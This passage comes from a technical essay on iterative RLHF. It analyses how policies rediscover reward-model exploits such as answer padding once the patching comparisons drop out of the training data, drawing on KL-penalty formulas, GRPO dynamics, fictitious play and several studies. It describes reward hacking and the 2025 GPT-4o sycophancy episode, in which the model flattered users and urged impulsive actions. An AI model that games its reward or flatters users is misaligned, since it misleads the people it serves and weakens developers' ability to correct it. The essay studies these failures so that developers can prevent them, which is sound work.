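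One cause of forgetting in language models probably doesn't carry over to reward models. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced much of the forgetting in models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters to the output weights of tokens (words or parts of words) that were missing from the new text. A change to the training algorithm aimed at this problem removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in the seven configurations that trained stably. A language model assigns a probability to every token at each step, so training can lower a token's probability merely because it never appears. A standard reward model has an output layer that produces a single score instead, so training doesn't push down a feature in this way when it is missing from the comparisons. A policy trained by DPO still has the original kind of output layer and could be affected.

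Together, these experiments make it plausible that a warm-started reward model would lose a penalty through interference. None of them tracks a patch for a known exploit through later rounds, so how quickly this would happen is unknown.

### When losing the penalty matters

An exploit increases reward again only if the reward model's default weight on it is positive, or if it occurs together with another feature that the model rewards. If w goes from −2 to 0, the reward model stops penalizing padding but gives the policy no reason to pad. If the default is −0.5, padding still lowers the reward after the patch has gone.

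The default is hard to predict. A reinitialised reward model usually begins with a random scoring layer, as in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, so its initial scores are meaningless. How it eventually scores padding depends on how the base model represents padded answers and what the reward model learns about other features. If the comparisons favour detailed answers and the network represents padding as a kind of detail, padding will score well even if it never appears in the data.

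Christian and colleagues show that a base model's influence on a reward model can persist through training. They trained reward models from two base models, Llama and Gemma, on identical comparisons, then had them rank one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma versions favoured words about love and relationships. Training narrowed the gap at first, but in a run on about 77,000 comparisons it stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Largely removing the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. The study did not measure padding, but it gives good reason to expect that two developers using the same data could end up with reward models that have different defaults.

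Data that is neutral about length does not guarantee a neutral reward model either. *A Long Way to Go* balanced its comparisons so that, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. In the simplified model, this would pull the weight on length to zero. On one dataset the reward model still preferred longer answers, but on another, the policy trained with the balanced data wrote shorter answers than it had before reinforcement learning. If balanced comparisons can leave a preference for length in place, comparisons with no differences in length are even less likely to remove it.

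The default can also be very wrong in places the data never covers. McKinney and colleagues trained policies in a small simulated world with two rooms, where the true reward came from staying in the inner one. The policies mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little about the outer room, and single reward models sometimes wrongly gave it high scores. Some of the new policies trained on these models did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse. Averaging five reward models prevented these failures. Padding is a less extreme case because a language model has been trained on plenty of wordy text, but the comparisons similarly fail to constrain the scores of answers they don't cover.

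A reward model's default can also be to penalize an exploit. According to *One Bias After Another*, several newer reward models may prefer concise answers because their developers tried to remove a preference for long ones. If the preference for concise answers persisted in the default, a developer could discard an old padding patch and see no padding return. The same developer might then be unprepared when a different exploit, which the default rewards, came back after the same kind of retraining.

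### When other rewards outweigh the penalty

A penalty can also stop working when the reward model that contains it hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a probable case. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

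The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial in isolation. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the problem because they can favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish the signals' weights or an experiment that separated their effects.

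A reward system could lose a penalty when the developer changes how its signals are weighted. Suppose the primary signal takes 2 points off a flattering answer and the user-rating signal adds 3. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total is −1, so flattery is penalised. With equal weights of 0.5, the total is +0.5, so flattery is rewarded. The primary reward model still applies the same penalty, and the comparisons that taught it to penalise flattery may all still be in its training data.

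When other reward signals outweigh a penalty, the effect on the policy is the same as if the reward model had lost the penalty. A developer can distinguish the two cases by scoring matched pairs of flattering and plain answers with each reward signal separately. If the primary reward model still gives flattery lower scores, the problem is how the signals are combined, and restoring old comparisons to its training data would help little. OpenAI's pre-release evaluations at the time did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users looked good, and the company released the model.

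## How the policy finds the exploit again

Once the reward model has lost its penalty for padding, padding returns only after the policy has produced some padded answers and the new reward model has scored them above the alternatives. Lambert explains in the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of his textbook that the main RLHF algorithms learn from recently generated responses and do not store old ones, so a padded answer from two rounds ago has no effect on today's update. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the more general point that exploration determines which behaviours the reward function evaluates.

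### How common padding would become

The earlier expression for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β also determines how often that policy pads. If padding adds w points to the score, and the reward model otherwise scores padded and concise answers alike, then

odds of padding = odds in the reference model × exp(w/β).

If the reference model pads 1% of its answers, its odds of padding are 1 to 99. With the weights from the earlier example, the best policy would pad as often as the table shows.

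| Weight on padding | Padding rate at β = 0.1 | Padding rate at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 (penalty lost, default favours padding) | 60% | 2.7% |
| 0 (penalty lost, default neutral) | 1% | 1% |
| −2 (patch working) | 2 in 100 billion | 2 in 10,000 |

A stronger KL penalty limits how far padding can come back, but it also leaves much more padding while the patch is working. The padding rate does not reach zero under either the stronger or the weaker penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy under a KL penalty gives some probability to every response the reference model can produce.

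If padded answers also earn the earlier example's 0.8 points for seeming thorough, the formula gives a padding rate of 97% at β = 0.1, even when padding itself has zero weight.

### Resetting the policy or continuing from the last one

Suppose the new reward model gives padding +0.5 and β is 0.1. The developer can start the next round of policy training from either the reference model or the previous round's policy. Wolf and colleagues varied this choice in their experiments.

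A policy reset to the reference model pads about 1,000 of its first 100,000 responses. The reward model scores those responses highly, so training makes padding more common from the first updates. A policy continued from the fully patched optimum would pad only about one response in 48 billion. Both policies are trained against the same faulty reward model, but the reset erases everything the policy learned from the patch.

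If the continued policy does pad, the KL term adds to the incentive. In the modified reward that Ziegler and colleagues used, a response gets a bonus when the policy produces it less often than the reference model does. At the patched optimum, this bonus is about 2 points for a padded answer, which exactly offsets the penalty. Once the weight rises to +0.5, a padded answer has a total advantage of 2.5 points.

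That bonus depends on keeping the original model as the reference. If a developer made the previous round's policy the new reference, the bonus would start at zero. Even the best policy would then pad only about 3 times in a billion, because the formula would multiply the patched policy's odds of padding rather than the original model's.

### How much padding survives the patch

Real training is unlikely to get anywhere near 2 in 100 billion. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They sort answers into good and bad and follow the share of bad ones, p, which here can stand for padded answers. In the simplest version,

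dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)².

J is the probability that the grader rewards a good answer minus the probability that it rewards a bad one, η is the learning rate, and σ measures the spread of the rewards. While the patch works, J is positive and padding declines, but the factor p² makes the decline very slow once padding is rare. Late in training, p shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, or to 1/t² if the grader never fails a good answer. Reducing p from 1% to 2 in 100 billion would multiply the training time by about 480 million under the slower law and by about 22,000 under the faster one.

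The reward also gives the policy little reason to make padding even rarer. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) shows that a policy's KL-regularised reward falls short of the maximum by β times the KL divergence between that policy and the best one. In the example, a policy that still pads one in 1,000 answers loses only 0.0017 points, although it pads 48 million times as often as the best policy would. A developer could not see that gap on a noisy reward curve, but the policy would still produce about 100 padded answers in its next 100,000, enough for a new reward model to reinforce.

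The reward curve is also a poor guide after the penalty is gone. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) gives the corresponding result for a policy that is optimal for one reward but judged by another. When the weight is +0.5, a policy that never pads would score only 0.09 points below the new maximum, so a developer would have little sign that padding could earn more reward.

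Giving rare bad answers more influence on training can leave less of the exploit in the policy. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average reward with −λ log E[exp(−r/λ)], which falls steeply when even a few answers score badly. With λ at 0.5, if one answer in 1,000 contains padding that lowers its reward by 2 points, this objective falls by 0.026, compared with 0.002 for the ordinary average. The method preserved safety training and mathematical ability better than GRPO during later fine-tuning on other tasks. The paper does not apply it to patched reward exploits.

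### How fast padding spreads

When the reward model starts to favour padding, J becomes negative and the same equation predicts change in the opposite direction. Rad and colleagues tested this prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. This supports the predicted turning point, but the experiment did not test how quickly a very rare behaviour grows.

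How fast a rare behaviour is predicted to grow depends on the form of the update. Under the equation above with a noisy grader, going from 0.1% to 0.2% takes ten times as long as going from 1% to 2%. Rad and colleagues also describe a variant that limits how far each step moves the policy, in which a rare behaviour grows in proportion to its current share, so each doubling takes about the same time. A policy that pads 2 in 100 billion answers would need about 29 doublings to reach 1%, and padding could become common within a few more. Both calculations describe average behaviour over unlimited samples. A real run that never generates a padded answer gets no direct signal from padding.

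*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar equation, in which a response's probability changes in proportion to its current value multiplied by a sum over sampled responses. The sum includes responses to other prompts, so rewarding detailed answers to one question could make padding more likely in answers to another. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also describes rich-get-richer dynamics, in a simplified model of how the starting policy affects later training.

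The exploit may return in a different form. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, suppression makes the different kinds of bad answer more equally likely, while reinforcement concentrates probability on the most common kind. A policy that once padded its answers with extra examples might, after the patch, produce small and nearly equal amounts of examples, disclaimers and repetition. Chance could then decide which of them becomes dominant when padding is rewarded again. A developer who checks only for extra examples might miss padding that returns as disclaimers or repetition.

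### Sampling, bonuses and prompts

GRPO can reinforce padding directly only when a group contains a padded answer. With eight answers per prompt, about 7.7% of groups contain at least one if the policy pads 1% of the time, but only 0.8% if it pads 0.1% of the time. Standard GRPO divides score differences by their spread within the group, so if the other seven answers all score the same, the padded one gets an advantage of about 2.6 whether w is 0.5 or 0.05. Real scores also vary for many other reasons, and that variation would usually outweigh the effect of the smaller weight.

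Sampling temperature affects how often rare answers appear. At each token, a temperature of T raises the odds between any two candidates to the power 1/T. Suppose the counselling model that learned to open with "Okay" has been patched, and the odds of that opening against a single alternative are now 1 to 999. A temperature of 1.5 raises its frequency from 0.1% to about 1%, while a temperature of 0.7 lowers it to about 5 in 100,000. If the frequency starts at 2 in 100 billion, a temperature of 1.5 raises it to only 8 in 100 million. The effect on padding is harder to calculate because padding involves many tokens. A high temperature also makes the rest of the answer more erratic.

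Some developers add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for unusual or varied responses. The policy can receive this bonus for padding only if it still produces some padded answers. In the odds formula, a bonus of 0.5 for padding has the same effect as raising w by 0.5. With w at zero and β at 0.1, it would raise the best policy's padding rate from 1% to 60%. A novelty bonus would presumably shrink as padding became familiar, so padding might not stay that common, but by then the policy would have produced many padded answers for the reward model to score.

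The choice of prompts may matter more than either setting. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 prompts ask for a detailed explanation, and that the patched policy pads a fifth of those answers and none of the others. The reward model then receives 200 padded answers, even though a test on ordinary questions finds no padding. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, a behaviour changes fastest on prompts where the policy shows it about half the time. Padding could therefore grow first on prompts that ask for detail, then spread to other prompts through the shared weights.

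An exploit that raises the score on many kinds of prompt may also have an advantage over one that works on only a few. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training selects for reasoning about how to obtain reward. In that model, such reasoning could start out rarer and still dominate if the training tasks were more diverse. Padding is a much simpler habit, but it can also raise the score on many unrelated prompts, whereas a mannerism such as using the word "galactic" mainly suits stories.

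### How much of the old skill remains

A policy that rarely pads may still be able to. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tends to change little beyond what the reward targets. Shenfeld and colleagues used it without a KL penalty to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and the model's scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed. They explain that this training reweights answers the model already gives some of the time, so it tends to settle on a solution close to the original model. *Retaining by Doing* found that removing the KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions.

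If these results carry over to a patched exploit, the policy probably keeps the skills it used for padding, such as adding examples and restating points, because they are also useful in good answers. But a continued policy should keep its habit of writing concisely through later rounds, provided nothing rewards padding in the meantime. Neither study penalised a behaviour and then tried to bring it back, so both claims are inferences from how well models kept abilities that training had not targeted.

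A policy may retain less of its old behaviour once its answers have become very uniform. *Retaining by Doing* simulated this with simple bell-shaped distributions, using stand-ins for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. When the starting policy had a single peak, the reinforcement learning stand-in lost 70% of the overlap with old behaviour, compared with 64% for the fine-tuning one. When the policy had two peaks, the reinforcement learning stand-in could move one to the new task and leave the other largely intact. Bai and colleagues noticed that reinforcement learning makes responses less varied, so several rounds of it could weaken both the old skill and the habit that replaced it.

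Another approach is to try to remove the skill itself. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) used a monitor to detect exploits during training and confined what the model learned from them to a separate set of parameters, which they deleted afterwards. In small models with simple monitors, this could prevent exploits, including some the monitors couldn't detect. If the deleted parameters contained most of the skill, a later reward model that favoured the exploit would have less of it to reinforce. But preventing an exploit during one run is weaker evidence that the skill is gone than showing that the model relearns it slowly.

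No published experiment appears to have measured how many updates a patched reward exploit takes to return after its penalty disappears. The nearest evidence comes from safety training. Sabbaghi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make Qwen models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model safer, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. A model's safety scores fell further as fine-tuning moved it away from its safety-trained version, measured by KL divergence, and larger models lost less safety. The mathematics training didn't reward unsafe answers, so an exploit that the reward model scores highly might return faster. These results relate the loss of safety to how far the model moved, so they can't be used to estimate how many updates an exploit takes to return.

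A new framework could help explain why an exploit returns, as well as when. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers report verifying it across several reinforcement learning set-ups and models. They aim to let developers address the cause of an unwanted trait. For padding, the cause might be a positive weight on padding itself, a reward for the details that accompany it, or the KL term's pull towards a reference model that pads. Restoring the old comparisons would deal most directly with a positive weight on padding. If the reference model were responsible, the developer could replace it with one that pads less.

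## Why exploits can return in cycles

Padding is rarely a reward model's only weakness. When a patch stops padding from raising the reward, training may lead the policy to another exploit, and the next comparisons will then be about that one. A developer who discards old comparisons can therefore keep patching the same few exploits. Wolf and colleagues raise this possibility when they ask whether repeated rounds of RLHF fix overoptimisation, only delay it, or sustain it in a recurring cycle.

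### A model with three exploits

Suppose a reward model has three exploits, A, B and C, which add 3, 2 and 1 points to an answer's score. Honest answers get no extra points. At the start of each round, the developer collects comparisons of the latest policy's answers, and these penalise whichever exploit that policy was using. The developer then retrains the reward model from the base checkpoint, and the new policy uses the highest-scoring exploit that the training data does not penalise. In round 1, the data penalises none of the exploits, so the policy uses A.

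| Data rule | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest-only retraining | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Two-round window | A | B | C | A | B | C | A | B |
| Three-round window | A | B | C | honest | A | B | C | honest |
| Accumulation | A | B | C | honest | honest | honest | honest | honest |

Under latest-only retraining, the comparisons in round 2 penalise A, so the policy switches to B. The comparisons in round 3 penalise B and contain nothing about A, so the policy returns to A. Every patch appears to work, because the exploit it targets is gone in the next round. C never appears, although the reward model would reward it. If the developer later switched to a two-round window, C would first appear then and might look like a problem caused by the change.

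The length of the window determines how often an exploit returns. If the policy uses A in round t, the comparisons against A arrive in round t + 1 and stay in a window of W rounds through round t + W. In round t + W + 1 they are gone, and the policy returns to A because A earns the most reward. This cycle repeats every W + 1 rounds. B returns on the same schedule one round after A, and C one round after B if the window is long enough for the policy to reach C.

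A longer window also gives more honest rounds, but only once it covers at least as many rounds as there are exploits. With three exploits and a window of 20 rounds, the policy is honest for 18 of every 21 rounds. With ten exploits and a window of nine rounds, there are no honest rounds. Each honest round adds comparisons that contain no exploits, and these eventually push the comparisons that patched the exploits out of the window. Exploit A then returns after 18 honest rounds, when a developer could easily have concluded that the problem was solved.

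### What the model assumes

The regular cycle depends on reinitialising the reward model each round. A warm-started model keeps its old penalties, and if later training preserves them, even latest-only retraining produces A, B, C and then honest answers from then on. Interference from later training can make the sequence irregular. Suppose each patch takes 4 points off an exploit's score, and each later round without that exploit removes a quarter of the remaining penalty. The first ten rounds are then A, B, C, A, honest, B, A, honest, C, A. The policy still returns to A, but the exploits don't recur in a simple rotation.

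The model also depends on the assumption that every exploit is rewarded by default, which need not be true. If A was originally rewarded because of misleading labels in an early round, those labels will drop out of the window too, and A may never return.

Patches in the model are perfect, but weak patches can produce the same cycle as lost data. Suppose the patch for A only halves its reward, from 3 points to 1.5, and the patch for B halves its reward from 2 to 1. With accumulation, the policy uses A in round 1, B in round 2, and A again in round 3, because A's 1.5 points still exceed the 1 point from B or C. Latest-only retraining produces the same sequence. A developer therefore can't tell from the sequence alone whether the old comparisons are missing or were never strong enough.

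Imperfect suppression of A can help prevent its return, because a few remaining uses in the newest comparisons can renew the penalty. The interval between returns is W + 1 rounds if the policy rediscovers A within a single round. If rediscovery takes longer, the interval grows by the delay.

In the model, accumulation can reach honest answers because the list of exploits is finite. If the policy can always find a new exploit, accumulation gives A, B, C, D, E and so on, and never reaches an honest round. It still prevents patched exploits from returning, so a developer has to patch each one only once.

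### Replying to the last move or to the whole record

Game theorists have studied a similar contrast since about 1950. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors by taking turns to counter each other's last move. Paper follows rock, scissors follows paper, rock follows scissors, and the sequence never settles. In 1949 George W. Brown, then writing for the RAND Corporation, proposed a procedure now called fictitious play, which he published in 1951. Each player chooses the move that would do best against all the opponent's moves so far.

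Brown had the players take turns, but most later work has them move at the same time, as Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*. This can change the outcome, because two people who want to meet but start in different places may swap places and miss each other again if they move at the same time. RLHF is closer to Brown's version, since the developer alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy.

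Latest-only retraining fits the reward model to preference data from the latest policy alone. Accumulation fits it to data from every policy so far, as in fictitious play, and a sliding window falls in between. The policy's training usually differs from fictitious play, because the policy trains against only the newest reward model. In full fictitious play, it would train against the average of all the reward models so far.

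Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that Brown's procedure finds the value of any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The value is the average payoff that the first player can guarantee and the second can hold them to, if both may choose their moves at random. After each round, one can calculate the highest average payoff the first player could have got against the second player's past moves, and the lowest the second player could have held the first to, given the first player's past moves. Both averages converge to the value as more rounds are played.

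In a variant of the three-exploit model, the reward model can penalise only one exploit at a time and is updated only to reduce what the policy collects. If it always penalises the exploit just used, the policy alternates between A and B and collects an average of 2.5 points a round. Under fictitious play, which uses the whole record, the reward model would in the long run penalise A in 60% of rounds and B in 40%, while the policy would use A in 40% and B in 60%. The value of this game is 1.2 points a round. Using the whole record therefore roughly halves what the policy can extract, but the policy still uses an exploit in every round.

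The theorem concerns averages over many rounds, but a developer usually releases the latest policy. If that policy comes from a round in which A was not penalised, its users get A all the time rather than 40% of the time. The theorem also doesn't guarantee convergence within a useful number of rounds. The lecture notes *Fictitious Play* describe convergence in rock-paper-scissors as "pretty slow", even though the game has only three moves.

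Neural networks also fall outside the theorem's conditions because they have an enormous range of possible settings and training finds only approximate best replies. Mathematicians have since extended the result to some games with continuous choices and inexact replies, but the zero-sum condition remains a problem because a real reward model learns to predict raters' choices, not to minimise the policy's reward. Fictitious play can fail in games that are not zero-sum. Berger recounts that Lloyd Shapley found a game with three moves per player in which the players' beliefs about each other never converge. Krishna and Sjöström (1998), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, showed that fictitious play generally can't converge cyclically to an equilibrium in which both players mix more than two moves.

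Accumulation does better in the original three-exploit model because the reward model can penalise all three exploits at once. Berger's proof relies on similar logic. For a class of games in which a single quantity rises whenever either player improves their position, he shows that every switch under Brown's alternating rule is an improvement, so the players can't cycle. The number of penalised exploits plays the same role as that quantity in the three-exploit model. It can only rise under accumulation, but it can fall under a sliding window. Some developers of generative adversarial networks also keep old data, storing past generated images to train the network that detects fakes.

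### When a model changes its own training data

In some ways, the newer theory of performative prediction fits the reward model's situation better than game theory does. It studies models whose predictions change the data they are later retrained on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the borrower more interest, and so makes default more likely. A reward model changes its own data through the policy, because its scores determine which answers the policy writes and therefore which answers raters compare.

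Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the data that results from using it. Retraining on the latest data means choosing

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. Some problems have no stable model. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model must predict an outcome that is always 0 when the prediction is at least one half and always 1 when it is lower. Repeated retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0, although always predicting one half would give the lowest loss.

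Their main theorem gives three conditions under which retraining converges to a single stable model:

- The data must not change too sharply with the model. If the parameters move by some distance, the data may move by at most ε times as much, as measured by the earth mover's distance (the amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by how far).
- The loss must be smooth, so that its gradient changes by at most L times any change in the parameters or data.
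- The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least γ in every direction.

If ε is less than γ/L, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εL/γ. (L is written as β in the original paper, but here β already stands for the strength of the KL penalty.) If that factor is 0.6, at most 8% of the original distance is left after five rounds. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may still converge, but it is no longer guaranteed to.

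When comparisons don't differ in padding, the loss is flat with respect to the padding weight, so strong convexity fails in the same situation that erases a padding patch. Neural networks also violate strong convexity in other ways. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) measured the curvature of a small neural reward model's loss at 81 points during training and found that the loss curved downwards in at least one direction at every point.

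Wolf and colleagues argue that RLHF also tends to break the condition on how sharply the data can change. The data depend on the reward model through a trained policy, and a small change in the reward model can greatly change which policy is best. They conclude that the theorem's fast convergence is not guaranteed, though developers might get closer to it by adjusting the procedure.

Under the earlier formula for the best policy, if the reference model pads 1% of its answers and β is 0.1, raising the weight on padding from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the best policy's padding rate from 36% to 60%. At its steepest, the padding rate changes by 1/(4β) per unit of weight, which is 2.5 at this setting. The theorem requires ε to be below γ/L, which can never exceed 1. Wolf and colleagues used a β of 0.0001 in their experiments, which makes 1/(4β) equal to 2,500. A β above 0.25 would bring the figure below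 1, so a stronger KL penalty could help, though it would also limit what the policy can learn.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) made the theory more suitable for neural networks by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits reward models, because two networks with different weights can give identical scores. But the version of the condition in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) still limits how much the resulting data can differ when two models make similar predictions on the current data. That limit is hard to satisfy when the new reward model has lost the penalty on padding. The old and new models may agree on nearly every concise answer in the current data, yet the new one leads to a policy that pads and the old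 one does not.

### What old snapshots can add

Khorsandi and colleagues studied whether retraining converges more easily when it also uses data from earlier rounds, which they call snapshots. Under their assumptions, retraining on only the latest snapshot is guaranteed to converge when a certain ratio is below 1. The ratio rises with the data's sensitivity and falls as the loss becomes more strongly curved. Training on an equal mixture of the last two snapshots raises the threshold to 2/√3, or about 1.155. They proved convergence for averages of any fixed number of recent snapshots, but their best threshold so far comes from using two.

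They also found a limit on how much old data can help. For problems that meet the conditions of Perdomo and colleagues, no mixture of snapshots can guarantee to leave less than half the fraction of error that latest-only retraining leaves after each round. If latest-only retraining leaves 80%, a mixture can't guarantee to leave less than 40%. Reducing the error to 1% of its starting value would take about 21 rounds at 80% and about five at 40%, so a mixture could still need many fewer rounds.

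Khorsandi and colleagues simulated credit scoring in which loan applicants' features changed in response to the model. They retrained the model on windows of one, two or four snapshots, the latest half of the history, or all of it. Going from one snapshot to two nearly halved the change in loss caused by each new model, especially early on, and some benefit remained after 50 rounds. Larger windows helped further, with diminishing returns, and half the history worked about as well as all of it. Time and memory per round grew in proportion to the window.

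These diminishing returns may not apply to patches. The credit data shifted fairly smoothly, so a recent snapshot contained much of the same information as an older one. In the three-exploit model, however, the comparisons against A may exist in only one round, and no newer data can replace them. Using the latest half of the history, rounded up, would bring A back in rounds 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63. That is far better than a three-round window, which allows A in 25 of the first 100 rounds, but A would never stop coming back.

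They also prove a limit on accumulation. Mixing in old snapshots does not change which models are stable, so old data can help retraining reach a stable model but can't create one. The three-exploit model has no stable reward model under latest-only retraining, because a reward model that penalised all three exploits would lead to honest answers, and retraining on those alone would remove every penalty. Accumulation avoids this problem only because, in the three-exploit model, a patch keeps its full strength however small its share of the data becomes.

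In real training, the patch's share of the data can matter. In the earlier example, padded answers win only 12% of the time in the patch data. Suppose the training loss also includes a term, 0.005w², that keeps the padding weight w small. If the patch makes up a third of the data and the rest contains no differences in padding, the best weight is about −1.6. Once enough new rounds without padding differences have reduced the patch to 1% of the data, the best weight is about −0.3. The penalty on padding has lost about four fifths of its strength, even though the developer has discarded no data. The coefficient of 0.005 is deliberately high, so a real penalty would probably fade much more slowly.

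### When new data reinforces the error

An exploit can also persist because new comparisons train the reward model to favour it. In what Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse, the policy produces answers that the reward model overrates, the developer retrains the reward model on those answers, and the retraining strengthens the mistake. Forgetting differs because the new comparisons contain no evidence about the exploit.

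Accurate labels can produce this result if the reward model credits the wrong feature. Suppose the policy's answers have become both more accurate and more padded, and raters prefer them to a reference model's answers for their accuracy. In the simplified reward model, the preferred answer is usually the padded one, so d is +1 and each training step raises the weights on both padding and accuracy. The next policy pads more. Gauthier and colleagues reproduced this kind of confusion in a small simulation, where the reward model was a weighted sum of 50 features, only three of which affected true quality. Whenever the reward model underrated an answer, the update raised its weights in proportion to all the features present, including the useless ones. The policy relied more and more on the useless features, and true quality fell.

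Another route can begin when retraining corrects an error in the reward model, but only after the policy has moved to a region where the reward model is wrong in a new way. This resembles a move from A to B in the three-exploit model. It becomes a cycle only if the correction for A later disappears.

Of these studies, their simulation with a neural reward model comes closest to testing the data rules. The policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space, where quality was highest at one target. Each of 4,000 iterations added five new samples to the reward model's training data, so a buffer of 50 samples covered the last ten iterations. Buffers of 1, 50 and 500 samples did not consistently prevent collapse across five runs, and even the largest held only 2.5% of the samples collected by the end. Keeping the full history brought the policy close to the best possible quality. The reward model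 was warm-started from its previous weights, but those weights alone did not preserve enough of what it had learned from the discarded samples.

The collapse also depended on the reward model's size. With the buffer fixed at 50 samples, replacing the model's two hidden layers of 32 units with layers of 256 largely eliminated it. A small network may have to lose accuracy in old regions to fit new ones, much like the reward model that can penalise only one exploit at a time. The samples also had exact quality scores instead of comparisons, and the researchers measured overall quality, not the return of particular exploits. The result supports keeping old data, but it doesn't confirm the W + 1 rule.

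Gauthier and colleagues propose changing the policy's training instead of the data. Standard training treats the reward model as fixed. Their method calculates how each answer would affect the reward model after retraining, and adds a correction that discourages answers the reward model currently overrates. The exact correction requires knowing each answer's true quality, so a practical version relies on the reward model's last update. If an answer's score has just fallen, the reward model was probably overrating it, and the correction lowers the answer's reward further.

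Both versions were tested on a Llama model with one billion parameters, with another language model supplying the preferences. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, a judge preferred the version that used true preferences to standard training in 63% of cases, excluding ties, and preferred the practical version to standard training in 55%.

The practical version of the correction could backfire if the developer also discarded old patches. When latest-only retraining drops the comparisons against A, A's score rises sharply from one reward model to the next. The correction would then give the policy extra reward for returning to A, as if the old reward model had underrated it. Gauthier and colleagues did not test this combination. In their language-model experiment, each reward model continued from the last, and they did not vary how much old data it used.

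## Experiments that compare old, new and combined preference data

Wolf and colleagues ran the most direct test of these data rules on language models. Over four rounds of RLHF, they trained reward models on the latest comparisons, on a sample from every round, or on everything collected so far. Training on everything worked best. This result is weaker evidence about lost patches than it first appears, because by the last round training on everything also gave the reward model four times as much data, and the researchers measured overall quality, not whether any particular exploit returned.

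### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating RLHF. The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters.

In each round, the newest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better response in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model from the same base checkpoint, making five passes through the data, and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the trained reward model and the gold model. They repeated most set-ups with eight random seeds, but had only enough compute to run latest-only retraining with four.

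They compared policies that had moved equally far from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). For a response of the maximum length, 256 tokens, 200 nats is about 0.8 per token, so a typical token is a little over twice as likely as it was under the starting model. With β at 0.0001, the KL penalty subtracted only 0.02 points from the reward at 200 nats, so it did little to stop the policies from moving that far and exploiting any errors in the reward models.

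The table shows what each rule supplied in round four. The last column follows from the five passes and a batch size of 32.

| Data rule | New comparisons | Old comparisons | Training updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest-only retraining | 1,000 | 0 | About 156 |
| Equal-sized sample from all rounds | 250 | 750 | About 156 |
| Accumulation | 1,000 | 3,000 | 625 |

Accumulation gave the highest gold scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. The equal-sized sample did only slightly better than latest-only retraining. All three clearly beat a single round of RLHF. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy's gold score collapsed below zero, while the fourth-round policies stayed above zero under every data rule.

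The contrast between latest-only retraining and a single round is the cleanest of these, because both reward models were trained on the same number of preference comparisons (1,000). The responses being compared came from different policies. Fresh comparisons evidently prevented the collapse even without old ones.

Wolf and colleagues report that the last round generally outperformed the earlier ones, with gains flattening after the third. This is some evidence against a strong version of the cycle in the three-exploit model, because a policy that simply alternated between two exploits should have done about as badly in round three as in round one. But a narrow exploit could still have returned while everything else improved, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every setup the researchers tested.

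### More data or better memory

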